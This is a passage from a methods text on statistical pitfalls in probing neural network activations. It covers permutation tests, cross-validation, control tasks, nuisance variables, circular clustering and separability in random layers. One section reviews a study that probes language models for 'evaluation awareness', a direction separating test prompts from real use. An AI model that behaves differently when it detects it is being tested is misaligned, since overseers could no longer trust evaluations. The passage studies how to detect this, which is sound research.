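The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.05 with 19 shuffles and 0.001 with 999. Bullinaria compared his true score of 0.98 on the 511 training points with a single random score of 0.61. One shuffle can't give a p-value below 0.5, however large the gap. With 999 shuffles he would almost certainly have got 0.001, since 0.98 is almost 13 standard deviations above the chance average. On his first 160 points every shuffle would tie with the true labels at 1.0000, and the p-value would be 1. (Rounding errors can break such ties, so scores that differ only in the last few decimals should count as equal.)

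With very few points, one can score every possible labelling. The groups {1, 2, 3} and {5, 6, 7} have a high B/S of 0.857, but there are only 20 ways to label six points three and three, and two of them reach that score (the true labelling and the same one with the labels swapped). The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1.

A small p-value doesn't imply a large separation. For 14,766 points in 300 dimensions, a B/S of 0.03 would be about six standard deviations above the chance average of 0.02, but the labels would account for only about one percentage point more of the variance than expected by chance.

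### Choosing what to shuffle

The test assumes that, if the labels were irrelevant, every shuffled labelling would have been as likely as the true one. This assumption often fails when points are related. In the earlier example with 50 words in 20 sentences each, the right procedure is to shuffle the labels among the 50 words and give each word's new label to all its vectors. If the researcher shuffled the labels among the 1,000 vectors individually, even meaningless labels could look highly significant.

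The same applies to Bullinaria's generated words, which share 464 endings. If the ending mostly determines the vowel sound, the shuffle should move labels between whole endings, not single words. If the data are matched pairs, with each prompt written in two versions, one for each group, the shuffle should swap labels only within pairs. With 16 pairs, this allows 2¹⁶ = 65,536 labellings.

### The best of many layers

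Suppose a researcher scores 511 points in each of 32 layers of 300 units and reports the highest B/S. With random labels, B/S averages 0.59 in any one layer, but if the layers varied independently, the highest of the 32 scores would average about 0.65. There would be an 81% chance that at least one layer passed a test at the 5% level. Neighbouring layers usually resemble each other, so the real inflation from picking the highest score is smaller, but it is hard to calculate.

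A permutation test can account for picking the highest-scoring of 32 layers without a separate correction. The researcher applies each shuffle of the labels to all 32 layers, records the highest score, and compares the highest score from the true labels with these shuffled maxima. Using the same shuffle in every layer preserves the similarity between layers. If the researcher also chose the number of principal components, the regularisation strength or the token position by score, they need to repeat that choice for each shuffle.

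### Held-out scores

Held-out scoring fits the direction on some points and scores it on others. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the points into five parts, fits the direction on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. If the labels are random and the two groups are equal in size, held-out accuracy averages about 50% in any number of dimensions, because the training points carry no information about the test labels.

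Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, used a cross-validated linear probe to test whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, register that an image is missing. They recorded hidden states for 1,000 questions, once with the real image and once with a black one, and trained the probe to tell the two conditions apart. In each of the nine models, the probe's accuracy was at least 0.99 at the best layer. For three of the models, they then randomly labeled the 1,000 real-image states, 500 per label, and trained the same probe on them. Each model's held-out accuracy, averaged across layers, was between 0.478 and 0.486, and no layer exceeded 0.53.

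The control was almost certain to score near 0.5, whatever the networks had learned. It mainly checks that no information leaks from the test data into the training data. The probe would have scored higher on its own training points. It used 128 principal components and trained on 800 states at a time, and a least-squares probe of that size gets about 67% of its training labels right even when they are random.

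Hong and Quan used a single random labelling, so they did not run a full permutation test. Accuracy on 1,000 randomly labelled points typically varies by about 0.016 from one labelling to the next, so averages slightly below 0.5 are not surprising. The gap between 0.53 and 0.99 is too wide for more shuffles to change the conclusion.

Held-out scores are unreliable if related items appear in both the training and the test data. If each of the 50 words is given a random label and the 1,000 vectors are split at random, every word will almost certainly appear in both sets. A probe with enough dimensions can then memorize each word's label and score close to 100%, even though the labels are meaningless. Splitting by word brings the score back to about 50%.

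In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) probed language models that reason step by step. One chain of reasoning gives about 200 strongly correlated hidden states, so they kept all the states for a question in the same fold. They also chose the strength of regularisation without using the test fold. For each candidate value, they trained on three of the four training folds and scored the fourth, rotating through all four. They then refitted the probe with the best value and scored the test fold once.

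A held-out score still needs a comparison with chance. A probe that gets 13 of 20 test points right has an accuracy of 65%, but guessing by coin flip would do at least that well 13% of the time.

### When the two tests disagree

Bullinaria's 511 training points would easily pass a permutation test, yet the CDA direction failed on new words. Both can be true because a small p-value is evidence that the labels and activations are related in the points tested, but it doesn't guarantee that the fitted direction will capture that relation in other points.

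Cross-validation within the training words would help explain the failure. If the direction worked on training words left out of the fit but failed on the new words, a difference between the two sets of words would be a likelier cause than overfitting.

A permutation test can also miss structure that a test on held-out data would find. With 160 points and 300 units, every labelling gets a B/S of 1, so a permutation test on that score can never detect anything. The network did distinguish the two vowels, and a regularised probe might well have shown this on held-out words.

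One can combine cross-validation with a permutation test by using the cross-validated score as the test statistic. With 999 shuffles and five folds, this takes about 5,000 fits, which is little computation for a linear probe. It also avoids treating the five folds as independent experiments, which would be wrong because their training sets overlap.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Words recur in ordinary text, so a probe's test sentences can contain words from its training data, and the probe can succeed by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this memorization. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb, using 45 tags.

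Their control task gives each word type (a distinct word, not a single occurrence) a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags. The tag applies to every occurrence of the word, so if "cat" draws the verb tag, every "cat" counts as a verb. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe has to identify the word from its activation vector and memorise its tag. Even a probe that memorised every tag in the training data would score below 100%, because some test words never occur in the training sentences.

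Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives the results for ELMo's first contextual layer, in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
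| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All five probes do about equally well on the real tags, but the large ones are almost as good at memorising random tags. Even the linear probe gets 71% of the random tags right. Selectivity rises reliably with smaller hidden layers, fewer training sentences and the right amount of weight decay, but not with dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to limit probes.

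A harder task is to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. Its control randomly assigns each word type one of three rules, which attach the word to itself, to the first word or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, and that probes use the word's identity as a shortcut to its part of speech.

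A control task can detect memorised words, unlike an ordinary shuffle. It gives each word a random tag that stays the same across sentences, so memorising the tags raises accuracy on new sentences. An ordinary shuffle gives each occurrence of a word its own random tag, so memorisation doesn't help and held-out accuracy stays at chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends control-task baselines but describes them as random labels for inputs. Taken literally, that describes an ordinary shuffle, which would miss memorised words.

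In the reading network, the two controls are nearly the same, because a one-syllable training word normally supplies only one vector for its "i". A more useful control there would assign a random label to each ending, so that "bind", "find" and "kind" shared a label. Accuracy on held-out words would then show how well a direction can do just by recognising endings.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* ran control tasks on 25 language models and found selectivity between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection, such as plural or past tense. For a word's base form, selectivity was close to zero, although accuracy in the early layers was between 0.8 and 1.0. The paper attributes that accuracy mostly to surface correlations. But the base form of "walked" is almost entirely determined by the word itself, just as its control label is, so a layer that encoded every word's identity perfectly would score well on both tasks.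 Near-zero selectivity suggests that the layer does little to group "walk" with "walked", but it isn't evidence that the layer fails to encode which word it is processing.

### Objections to selectivity

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues call it a false dichotomy to ask whether the representation encodes a property or the probe learned it. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the label. Any probe gives a lower bound on this information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so they recommend using the best probe available, whatever its size.

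They also object to the control task. Its ideal solution is a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training for each known word and guesses the most common tag for unknown words. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. They propose keeping the original labels and replacing each activation vector with one that depends only on the word type. For parts of speech, BERT's vectors gave more information than this baseline in only five of eleven languages, and by less than 9%.

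However, they point out that under their definition, if every sentence produces a unique set of vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the network. They acknowledge that Hewitt and Liang's work could instead be about how easily the information can be extracted, and urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly. Discriminant scores already restrict the analyst to weighted sums, which is one simple definition of easy extraction, so the case for ever larger probes is a weak objection to these scores.

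Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the dichotomy with an identity:

probe's loss = uncertainty of the labels − mutual information + probe's own error.

The loss can be low because the activations are informative or because the probe fits well, and Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate these two possibilities. Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are equivalent controls. Their evidence for this is weak, because the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16 across more than 10,000 probe settings in each of three languages. They consider this high because the accuracy and loss versions of the same control correlated no better.

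Their derivation also assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. That assumption fails in a control task, because each word keeps the same label and the activations help to identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy was substantially lower for probes on a random model than for probes on the trained one. Control accuracy also varied by layer in Hewitt and Liang's results, where the linear probe scored 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. Selectivity therefore depends on the layer as well as the probe's capacity.

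Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, accept the control task but object to scoring it by accuracy, which can be similar for real and random labels unless one tunes the probe. They instead count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, use the probes' predictions to compress the next batch, and repeat with larger batches. Labels that follow a simple rule soon become predictable and take few bits.

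On ELMo's first contextual layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the real tags took 96,000 bits to encode and the random ones 515,000. Accuracy and description length differ more in the layer below, where each word has the same vector in every sentence. The probe was more accurate on the random tags there (96.3% against 93.7%), presumably because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but always keeps its random tag. The real tags still took fewer bits, 173,000 against 302,000. Description length seems to be the better measure for large probes, but with a linear probe the gap in accuracy is already wide.

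### Shuffling within positions

A probe can also exploit something other than word identity, which requires a different control. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied each state from a chain of reasoning into a second run of the model, which had to answer the question directly. They labelled the state "recovering" if the second run answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't.

Linear probes predicted these labels on held-out questions with a mean AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B across 25 tasks. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is chance.) But earlier states recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position in the chain.

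Mehrafarin and Konstas tested this with two controls. The first, adapted from Hewitt and Liang, gives every position in the chain a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. Mean AUROC was 0.62 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, separately within each fold. This keeps the success rate at each position but randomises which questions succeed, so a probe can learn only the success rates. Mean AUROC fell to 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen.

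Position alone doesn't explain the overall result. The real probes scored higher than the within-position control in all 50 combinations of task and model, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen. The weakest case was Qwen on questions about causal judgement, where the real probes' AUROC was 0.52, only 0.04 above the control.

Shuffling labels within each position does not control for question difficulty. Easy questions may have more recovering states at every position, so a probe that distinguished easy questions from hard ones would also score above this control. Shuffling labels within each question would test that explanation because it keeps each question's success rate fixed, but it would no longer control for position.

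### Random directions

Some studies compare the fitted direction with a random one instead of shuffling the labels. This can't test for overfitting, because the random direction isn't fitted to anything. For 511 points in 300 dimensions with meaningless labels, a random direction has an average B/S of 0.002, while the CDA direction has 0.59. The fitted direction scores 300 times higher, a factor equal to the number of dimensions. A fair comparison would fit a direction to shuffled labels in the same way.

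Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary conversation. They took 16 pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and used the difference between the two mean activations as the direction. At the best layer of each of six models, it separated evaluation prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. They compare this with a random probe in an appendix and conclude that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness, not a generic property of the activations.

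The random probe doesn't rule out overfitting. By Cardini and colleagues' formula, a difference of means fitted to 32 randomly labelled points in 4,096 uncorrelated dimensions would give a B/S of 0.99 on those points, far above that of any random direction. The test data does address overfitting, because Heidari and colleagues scored the direction on 100 real conversations and 100 questions from an honesty benchmark, none of them among the 16 pairs, and repeated this with ten different samples.

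The best layer was chosen by its test score, but with 100 prompts per group, the AUROC of an uninformative direction typically varies by only about 0.04. So sampling noise across layers is unlikely to produce a value above 0.7.

Benchmark questions and real conversations differ in many ways, so even a random direction may separate them to some extent. Scoring a random direction measures how much. It can't establish that the fitted direction tracks evaluation rather than another difference, such as the style of the prompts.

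The comparison with a random direction was more informative elsewhere in the study, where Heidari and colleagues checked whether the fitted direction predicted how openly a model's responses showed awareness of being tested. The fitted direction's highest correlation in any layer was 0.188, in Qwen3-32B. A random direction reached 0.134 at its best layer in the same model, and it peaked higher than the fitted direction in four of the six models. The fitted direction therefore predicted individual responses little better than an arbitrary one would.

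## Could something other than the named property separate the groups?

Heidari and colleagues' direction separated evaluation prompts from ordinary conversations on new data, but those two groups also differ in style. Most real groups differ in several ways, such as length, topic, wording, source or position in a text. Statisticians call a difference the researcher isn't interested in a nuisance variable. If a nuisance variable tends to accompany the named property, a direction can score well by tracking the nuisance variable alone. Permutation tests and held-out scores don't reveal this, because the nuisance variable is correlated with the labels in both the old and new data.

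### Truth and negation

Suppose a researcher collects 500 true and 500 false statements to test whether a language model represents truth. Adding "not" to a true statement is an easy way to make a false one, so 400 of the false statements contain a negation, compared with 100 of the true ones.

A direction that responds only to negation classifies 80% of these statements correctly, with a B/S of 0.36. It would do equally well on new statements collected in the same way. Its accuracy changes only when the mix changes:

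| Test statements | Direction that tracks only negation | Direction that tracks only truth |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix | 80% | 100% |
| Negation equally common in both groups | 50% | 100% |
| Mix reversed, with most negations in true statements | 20% | 100% |

A fitted direction will usually track both the named property and any other property that helps separate the groups. Suppose one hidden unit represents truth and another represents negation, each with as much noise as signal. CDA on the true and false labels gives the negation unit 37% as much weight as the truth unit, with the opposite sign, because negation helps to predict the label. The fitted direction has a higher B/S than the truth unit alone (0.55 compared with 0.50), even though it is less purely about truth.

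### Matching the groups

The most direct remedy is to make negation equally common in both groups. For each fact, the researcher can write four statements: "Paris is in France", "Paris is not in France", "Paris is in Italy" and "Paris is not in Italy". Every word then appears equally often in the true and false statements, so no single word predicts the label.

A researcher who can't collect new statements can match the groups by discarding some of the old ones. Keeping 100 of each of the four kinds (true or false, with or without a negation) leaves 400 of the original 1,000. In a layer of 300 units, this raises the average B/S of random groups from 0.30 to 0.75, so matching can make the chance problem much worse.

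Matching also covers only the variables the researcher thought of. "Paris is in France" is probably more familiar than the other three sentences, so familiarity might still help to separate the groups. Random assignment also deals with differences the researcher didn't anticipate, apart from chance imbalances. It works for some properties, such as whether a model saw a text during training, but nobody can randomly assign truth to a statement.

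### Removing the nuisance from the activations

Another option is to keep all the statements and subtract the effect of negation. For each hidden unit, the researcher computes the average activation for statements with a negation and for those without, then subtracts the matching average from each statement's activation. A unit that responds only to negation will then have a value of zero for every statement.

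This subtraction also removes part of the truth signal from a unit that represents only truth. If the unit is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, its average is −0.6 over statements with a negation and 0.6 over those without. Subtracting these averages lowers its B/S from 1 to 0.64. If every false statement contained a negation and no true one did, the subtraction would remove the truth signal completely.

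Some researchers instead find the direction that best predicts the nuisance and delete it from the activations. In the example with two noisy units, the best direction for negation gives the truth unit 37% as much weight as the negation unit. Deleting that direction lowers the B/S for truth to 0.33, below the 0.50 for the truth unit alone. Fitting the negation direction on matched statements would avoid this loss, because truth would no longer help predict negation.

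A low score after removal is therefore ambiguous. A high score is more informative, but it rules out only the effects that the method removed. For example, subtracting a linear effect of length leaves any effect that appears only in very long texts.

### Testing where the property and the nuisance come apart

The researcher can also keep the original data and test the fitted direction on a different mix, as in the table above. High accuracy on the reversed mix would rule out negation as the main explanation. Low accuracy would show that the direction relies on negation, but the network might still represent truth along another direction. Cross-condition generalisation is a systematic version of this test.

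In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed five language models for properties that affect how people assign blame, such as whether someone acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent harm. To control for topic, they trained each probe on seven of their eight types of constructed story, which included stories set in companies and laboratories, and tested it on the eighth. The probe therefore couldn't succeed just by recognising a familiar setting. For stories based on real online posts, they used ordinary random folds, which give less protection against this.

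### Baselines that use only surface features

A surface-feature baseline is a classifier that uses simple features of the text, such as length or word counts, instead of the activations. In the negation example, its accuracy would be at least 80%. If a probe also reached 80%, that would be no evidence of anything beyond surface features, though the network might still represent truth. A probe that reached 95% would be using information that isn't in the baseline's features, but that information could be another surface feature.

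Yu and colleagues' baseline counted sequences of three to five characters in each story, with more weight on the distinctive ones. Their probes beat it across most layers in three of the five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B). In those models the probes' balanced accuracy approached 90% for intention and obligation, where 50% is chance. Yu and colleagues don't claim this advantage for the two smallest models, and they acknowledge that the probes don't beat the baseline in every model and layer.

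The baseline also seems to have been at a disadvantage, because its features came from the story alone. Each constructed story involves several people, and the researchers asked about each of them separately. In one story, a general doesn't know that there are workers inside a building, but a platoon leader and a soldier do. The correct label for foreknowledge therefore depends on which person the question is about, but the baseline's features would be identical for all three. A baseline that also received the question would be a fairer test.

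The probes' success probably doesn't come from another apparent advantage, their use of activations from after the model had written out its reasoning. On average, probes did slightly better at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything (73.8% against 71.1%).

### Telling seen benchmark items from unseen ones

Surface differences are a serious problem in detecting contamination, the presence of benchmark items in the training data of a model later tested on that benchmark. Researchers often take the unseen items from text published after the model was trained, so the seen and unseen items also differ in topic and vocabulary. If the model's activations separate the two sets, they may reflect these differences rather than whether the model was trained on the items.

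To account for this, *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) proposed training a linear probe at every layer to distinguish suspect items from reference items that the model supposedly never saw. The probe uses activations from just before the answer, because later ones could reveal whether the model knows the answer, which contamination itself would affect.

The control has two parts. One reruns the analysis with random labels, following Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. The other is the strongest classifier that Braun could build from the surface differences between the two sets. It uses:

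- the average of the token embeddings, before the model has processed them
- sequences of three to five characters
- simple statistics, including length, punctuation and the share of digits
- how predictable the text is to a different model, which was not trained on any of the candidate texts

Excess separability is the probe's accuracy minus the surface classifier's accuracy. Braun found that it is an unreliable test when there are many surface features. In simulations with surface differences and no contamination, a test based on the layer with the largest excess gave a false alarm 3% of the time with 96 surface features, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. With more features and the same number of items, the surface classifier became harder to fit, and its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57, which increased the probe's excess.

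Braun's solution was to test how accuracy changes across layers instead of how high it is. Write a_ℓ for the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ and a_s for the surface classifier's accuracy. If the weights w_ℓ sum to zero, then

Σ_ℓ w_ℓ(a_ℓ − a_s) = Σ_ℓ w_ℓ a_ℓ,

so the surface classifier's accuracy cancels. It still determines whether the two sets are similar enough for a verdict.

Surface differences can also become easier or harder to read from one layer to the next. To measure this, Braun divides some of the reference items into two groups that differ on a surface feature. The model should have seen neither group, so the probe's accuracy b_ℓ on this division reflects only surface differences. The final statistic is Σ_ℓ w_ℓ(a_ℓ − b_ℓ), and a permutation test gives its p-value. In one simulation where surface differences grew easier to read with depth, subtracting b_ℓ reduced false alarms from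 72% to 5%. However, a familiarity signal of equal strength in every layer would also cancel, so the test would miss it.

Braun applied the method to Pythia models, which were trained on a public text collection called the Pile, and to models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated with PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning. Those researchers had chosen the training items at random from the PIQA test file, so the seen and unseen items should differ only by chance.

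| Comparison | Surface classifier's accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, Wikipedia text split by date | 0.855–0.856 | No verdict |
| Pile training text against Pile validation text | 0.490–0.521 | p-values from 0.94 to 1.00 |
| PIQA items seen 50 times against unseen ones | 0.508–0.515 | p-values of 0.22 and 0.31 |
| PIQA items seen 7 times against unseen ones | 0.509–0.514 | p-values of 0.07 and 0.80 |

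On WikiMIA, a classifier that uses no information about the model being tested is right about 86% of the time, so a successful probe there would be weak evidence of memory. The statistic was positive for both models on WikiMIA, but the method does not allow a conclusion when the sets differ this much.

One PIQA result initially looked significant, with a p-value of 0.0075. It came from the items seen 7 times, although items seen 50 times should have left a stronger trace. Braun then repeated the division of the reference items with different random seeds. The correction's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled scores, and including this extra variation raised the p-value to 0.0745. (The table's PIQA results include it.)

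The study therefore found no evidence of contamination, even in models that had seen the items 50 times. Braun leaves open whether the models carry no linear familiarity signal or the method is too weak to find it. The clearest result is that the promising scores came from the set with the large surface difference, while the well-matched sets produced nothing reliable. Braun also acknowledges that beating a surface classifier would rule out only the features that classifier was given.

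### Groups made from the activations themselves

Researchers sometimes group the activations with a clustering algorithm instead of using labels from outside the network, then measure how well the groups separate. This is circular, because the algorithm is designed to form groups that separate well.

The points 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 are evenly spaced, but k-means, a common algorithm that minimises the scatter within clusters, divides them into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. This gives B/S = 0.77, while random splits into two groups of three average 0.20. Scores can also be high without separate clusters in large datasets. Cutting a large Gaussian cloud in half along any direction gives a B/S of about 0.64 along that direction, although the cloud has only one centre.

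Grouping can be circular even without a clustering algorithm. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who divide neurons into groups by their baseline activity and then use the same data to compare how the groups respond. A researcher would make a similar mistake by dividing prompts according to whether a certain hidden unit is active and then scoring that unit's layer.

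Labels taken from the network's output create a related problem, because the output weights already separate the groups. Bullinaria probably labelled his 14,766 generated words this way. If so, a direction that separated them perfectly was bound to exist.

### Why shuffling the labels doesn't help

Cluster labels are computed from the activations, so they will almost always pass a permutation test. Rerunning the clustering for each shuffle doesn't change this, because the algorithm doesn't use labels and would return the same clusters every time.

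Held-out scoring also fails if the researcher clusters all the points before splitting them into training and test sets. Each test point's label then depends on its position, so a direction fitted to the training points will usually predict that label well.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) explain in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that a valid test on the same data would need to establish how often the same search would find an effect this strong in pure noise. For clusters, this means generating datasets without clusters and rerunning the algorithm on each. Shuffling the labels doesn't do this, because it keeps the original activations and skips the search.

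A study of brain scans from people who judged pictures of objects showed how much circularity can inflate a classifier's accuracy. The researchers first used all the data to select the voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) that responded differently between conditions. They then trained a classifier on half of the scans and tested it on the other half. It identified both the type of object and the judgement task with more than 90% accuracy, but did equally well on random numbers. When they selected the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, it fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the type of object.

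The equivalent mistake with a neural network would be to use all the data to select the hidden units that best separate the groups, and only then set aside test points. A permutation test can account for this selection by repeating it after every shuffle of the group labels. It can account for choosing the best layer in the same way.

These mistakes were common in brain research. Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them. The distortion may be small or may not affect a paper's main claim, so they didn't conclude that all 57 were wrong.

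### Testing for a difference after clustering

Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, developed a test that accounts for the search. Their method considers only datasets that would have produced the same clusters. In effect, it works as follows:

1. Measure the distance d between the means of two clusters.
2. Move the two clusters closer together or further apart along the line between their means, and rerun the clustering at each distance.
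3. Record the distances at which the algorithm finds the same two clusters.
4. Among those distances only, calculate how often noise would produce one of at least d.

In one example, the observed distance is 4, and the algorithm finds the same clusters at any distance of at least 2.8. The test therefore compares 4 only with distances in that range. An ordinary test would also count smaller distances, which could not have produced these clusters, and so would make 4 look more surprising than it is.

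Gao and colleagues ran both tests on 600 immune cells of a single type, which a clustering algorithm had divided into three groups. The ordinary test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of groups, while their test gave 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. On a mixture of three real cell types, the p-values from their test were all below 10⁻²⁷, so it can detect real differences.

The test can also miss real differences. In a clustering of 107 penguins by bill and flipper length, it correctly found no significant difference between two clusters of the same species (p = 0.59). But it also found no significant difference for three of the five pairs of clusters from different species, even though the groups looked far apart. In those cases, the observed distance was close to the smallest distance that would have produced the same clusters, which leaves the test little power.

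The method assumes Gaussian noise with a known covariance, which may not hold for hidden-unit activations. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extends the method to k-means. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) presents a test for one feature at a time, which for a network could be a single hidden unit.

Gao and colleagues show that a seemingly simpler solution, splitting the data, fails in its obvious form. They clustered half of the points, assigned each remaining point to a cluster according to its nearest neighbours, and ran the ordinary test on only the remaining points. The test still gave far too many false positives, because those points' positions had determined their labels.

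Labels based on activations can be tested on fresh measurements that played no part in assigning them. With a language model, a researcher could cluster words by their activations in one set of sentences, keep those labels, and score the same words in different sentences. A high score would show that the words keep their relative positions, but not that they form distinct clusters, because words spread along a smooth gradient would also score high. This test wouldn't work for the reading network, which gives the same activations every time it reads the same word.

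Even if the clusters are real, a researcher who looks through one and calls it "past tense" has only proposed a name for it. To test the name, someone would need to label new words as past or present without looking at the activations, then check whether those labels match the clusters.

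## Did training create the separation?

Training may have contributed nothing to a separation, even one that reflects the named property in new data. In the reading network, a final "e" is already evidence of a long "i", so a weighted sum of the raw inputs could sort many words correctly without any hidden units.

Layers with random weights often preserve differences between groups in the input. They can also make groups linearly separable that were not separable in the input. Before crediting training with a separation, a researcher needs to know how well the same analysis separates the groups in an untrained network.

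### XOR with random hidden units

The standard example of groups that no line can separate is XOR ("exclusive or"). One group contains the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), whose coordinates match. The other contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose coordinates differ. Both groups have their mean at (½, ½), so B/S is 0 in every direction.

Suppose the points then pass through two ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero. The units have no biases, and their random weights are (1, −2) and (−3, 1).

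| Point | Coordinates | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | differ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | differ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Along the sum of the two units, B/S is 1, although nobody trained either unit.

The separation depends little on the exact weights. The first unit responds only to (1, 0), and so does any unit with a positive first weight and a larger negative second weight. With Gaussian weights, one unit in eight responds only to (1, 0), and another one in eight responds only to (0, 1). A layer of 20 random units contains at least one of each with probability 86%, and a layer of 40 with probability 99%. The other units don't prevent the separation, because the direction can have zero weight on them.

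The groups already differed in the input, and the two random units made them linearly separable. Four points are easy to separate by chance in a wide layer, but the same two units would also separate thousands of points scattered around the four corners, if no coordinate moved by more than 0.1. Two dimensions are far too few to fit arbitrary labels to that many points, so chance fitting doesn't explain the separation.

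### How wide must a random layer be?

Several theorems extend the XOR example to almost any pair of groups, provided that both lie in a bounded region and every point of one is at least some distance δ from every point of the other. The groups can be intertwined in complicated ways and can contain infinitely many points.

Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues prove in *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021) that two random ReLU layers make such groups linearly separable with high probability, if the layers are wide enough. The weights are Gaussian, and the biases are uniform over an interval. For finite groups, the first layer's width only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of points. The bound on the second layer's width grows as a power of the number of points, and that power rises steeply as δ shrinks. For arbitrary groups, the worst-case bound on width grows exponentially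 with the number of input dimensions. Much narrower layers are enough if the data lie in a few low-dimensional subspaces.

Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022), in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable*, show that one layer is enough. For finite groups, the proof works much like the XOR example:

1. Order the points by distance from the origin, farthest first.
2. For each point, find a unit that responds to it but not to any later point of the other group.
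3. Start with the innermost point and work outward. Give each point's unit an output weight with the sign of that point's group, large enough to outweigh the weights already set.
4. Show that a random unit has at least some probability q of meeting the condition in step 2 for a given point. A wide enough layer then probably contains a suitable unit for every point.

Suppose n points in d input dimensions lie within a distance R of the origin. If each unit's weights form a random vector of length 1 and its bias is uniform between −R and R, the groups are separable with probability at least 1 − η when the number of units p satisfies

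p ≥ ln(n/η)/q, where q = (δ²/8R²)^d / (8(d − 1)).

For the four XOR points, centred on the origin, the formula gives about 770 units for a 99% probability, although 40 were enough above. For 1,000 points in ten dimensions with δ = R, it gives nearly 900 billion. A second bound replaces d, the number of input dimensions, with a measure of the data's complexity that can be much smaller.

The theorem also guarantees a margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest point. But the guaranteed margin shrinks exponentially with the number of points, because each weight in step 3 has to outweigh the earlier ones. Even for the four XOR points, it is only about 0.00001.

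Results for realistic widths need stronger assumptions. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each of two groups lies in its own r-dimensional subspace and that the hidden units square their weighted sums. In the simplest case, one group lies on the horizontal axis and the other on the vertical axis. No line separates them, but squaring both coordinates turns (x, 0) into (x², 0) and (0, y) into (0, y²). The first coordinate minus the second is then positive for the first group and negative for the second, except at the origin, which belongs to both axes.

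With random weights, the required width grows roughly as r³/sin²θ, where θ is the smallest angle between the subspaces. Xu and colleagues estimate that r is around ten for the classes of CIFAR-10, which suggests a width of about a thousand units. In their experiments, a first layer that separated the groups at initialisation continued to do so throughout training. High separability in the early layers of a trained network may therefore have been present before training.

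These are sufficient conditions, and the first two theorems hold for arbitrary labels. Dirksen and colleagues point out that a random network followed by a fitted boundary can memorise the labels of any finite set of distinct points. It is therefore not safe to assume that an untrained layer would fail to separate the classes, but finding out how well a particular untrained layer separates them requires measurement.

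### What researchers found in untrained networks

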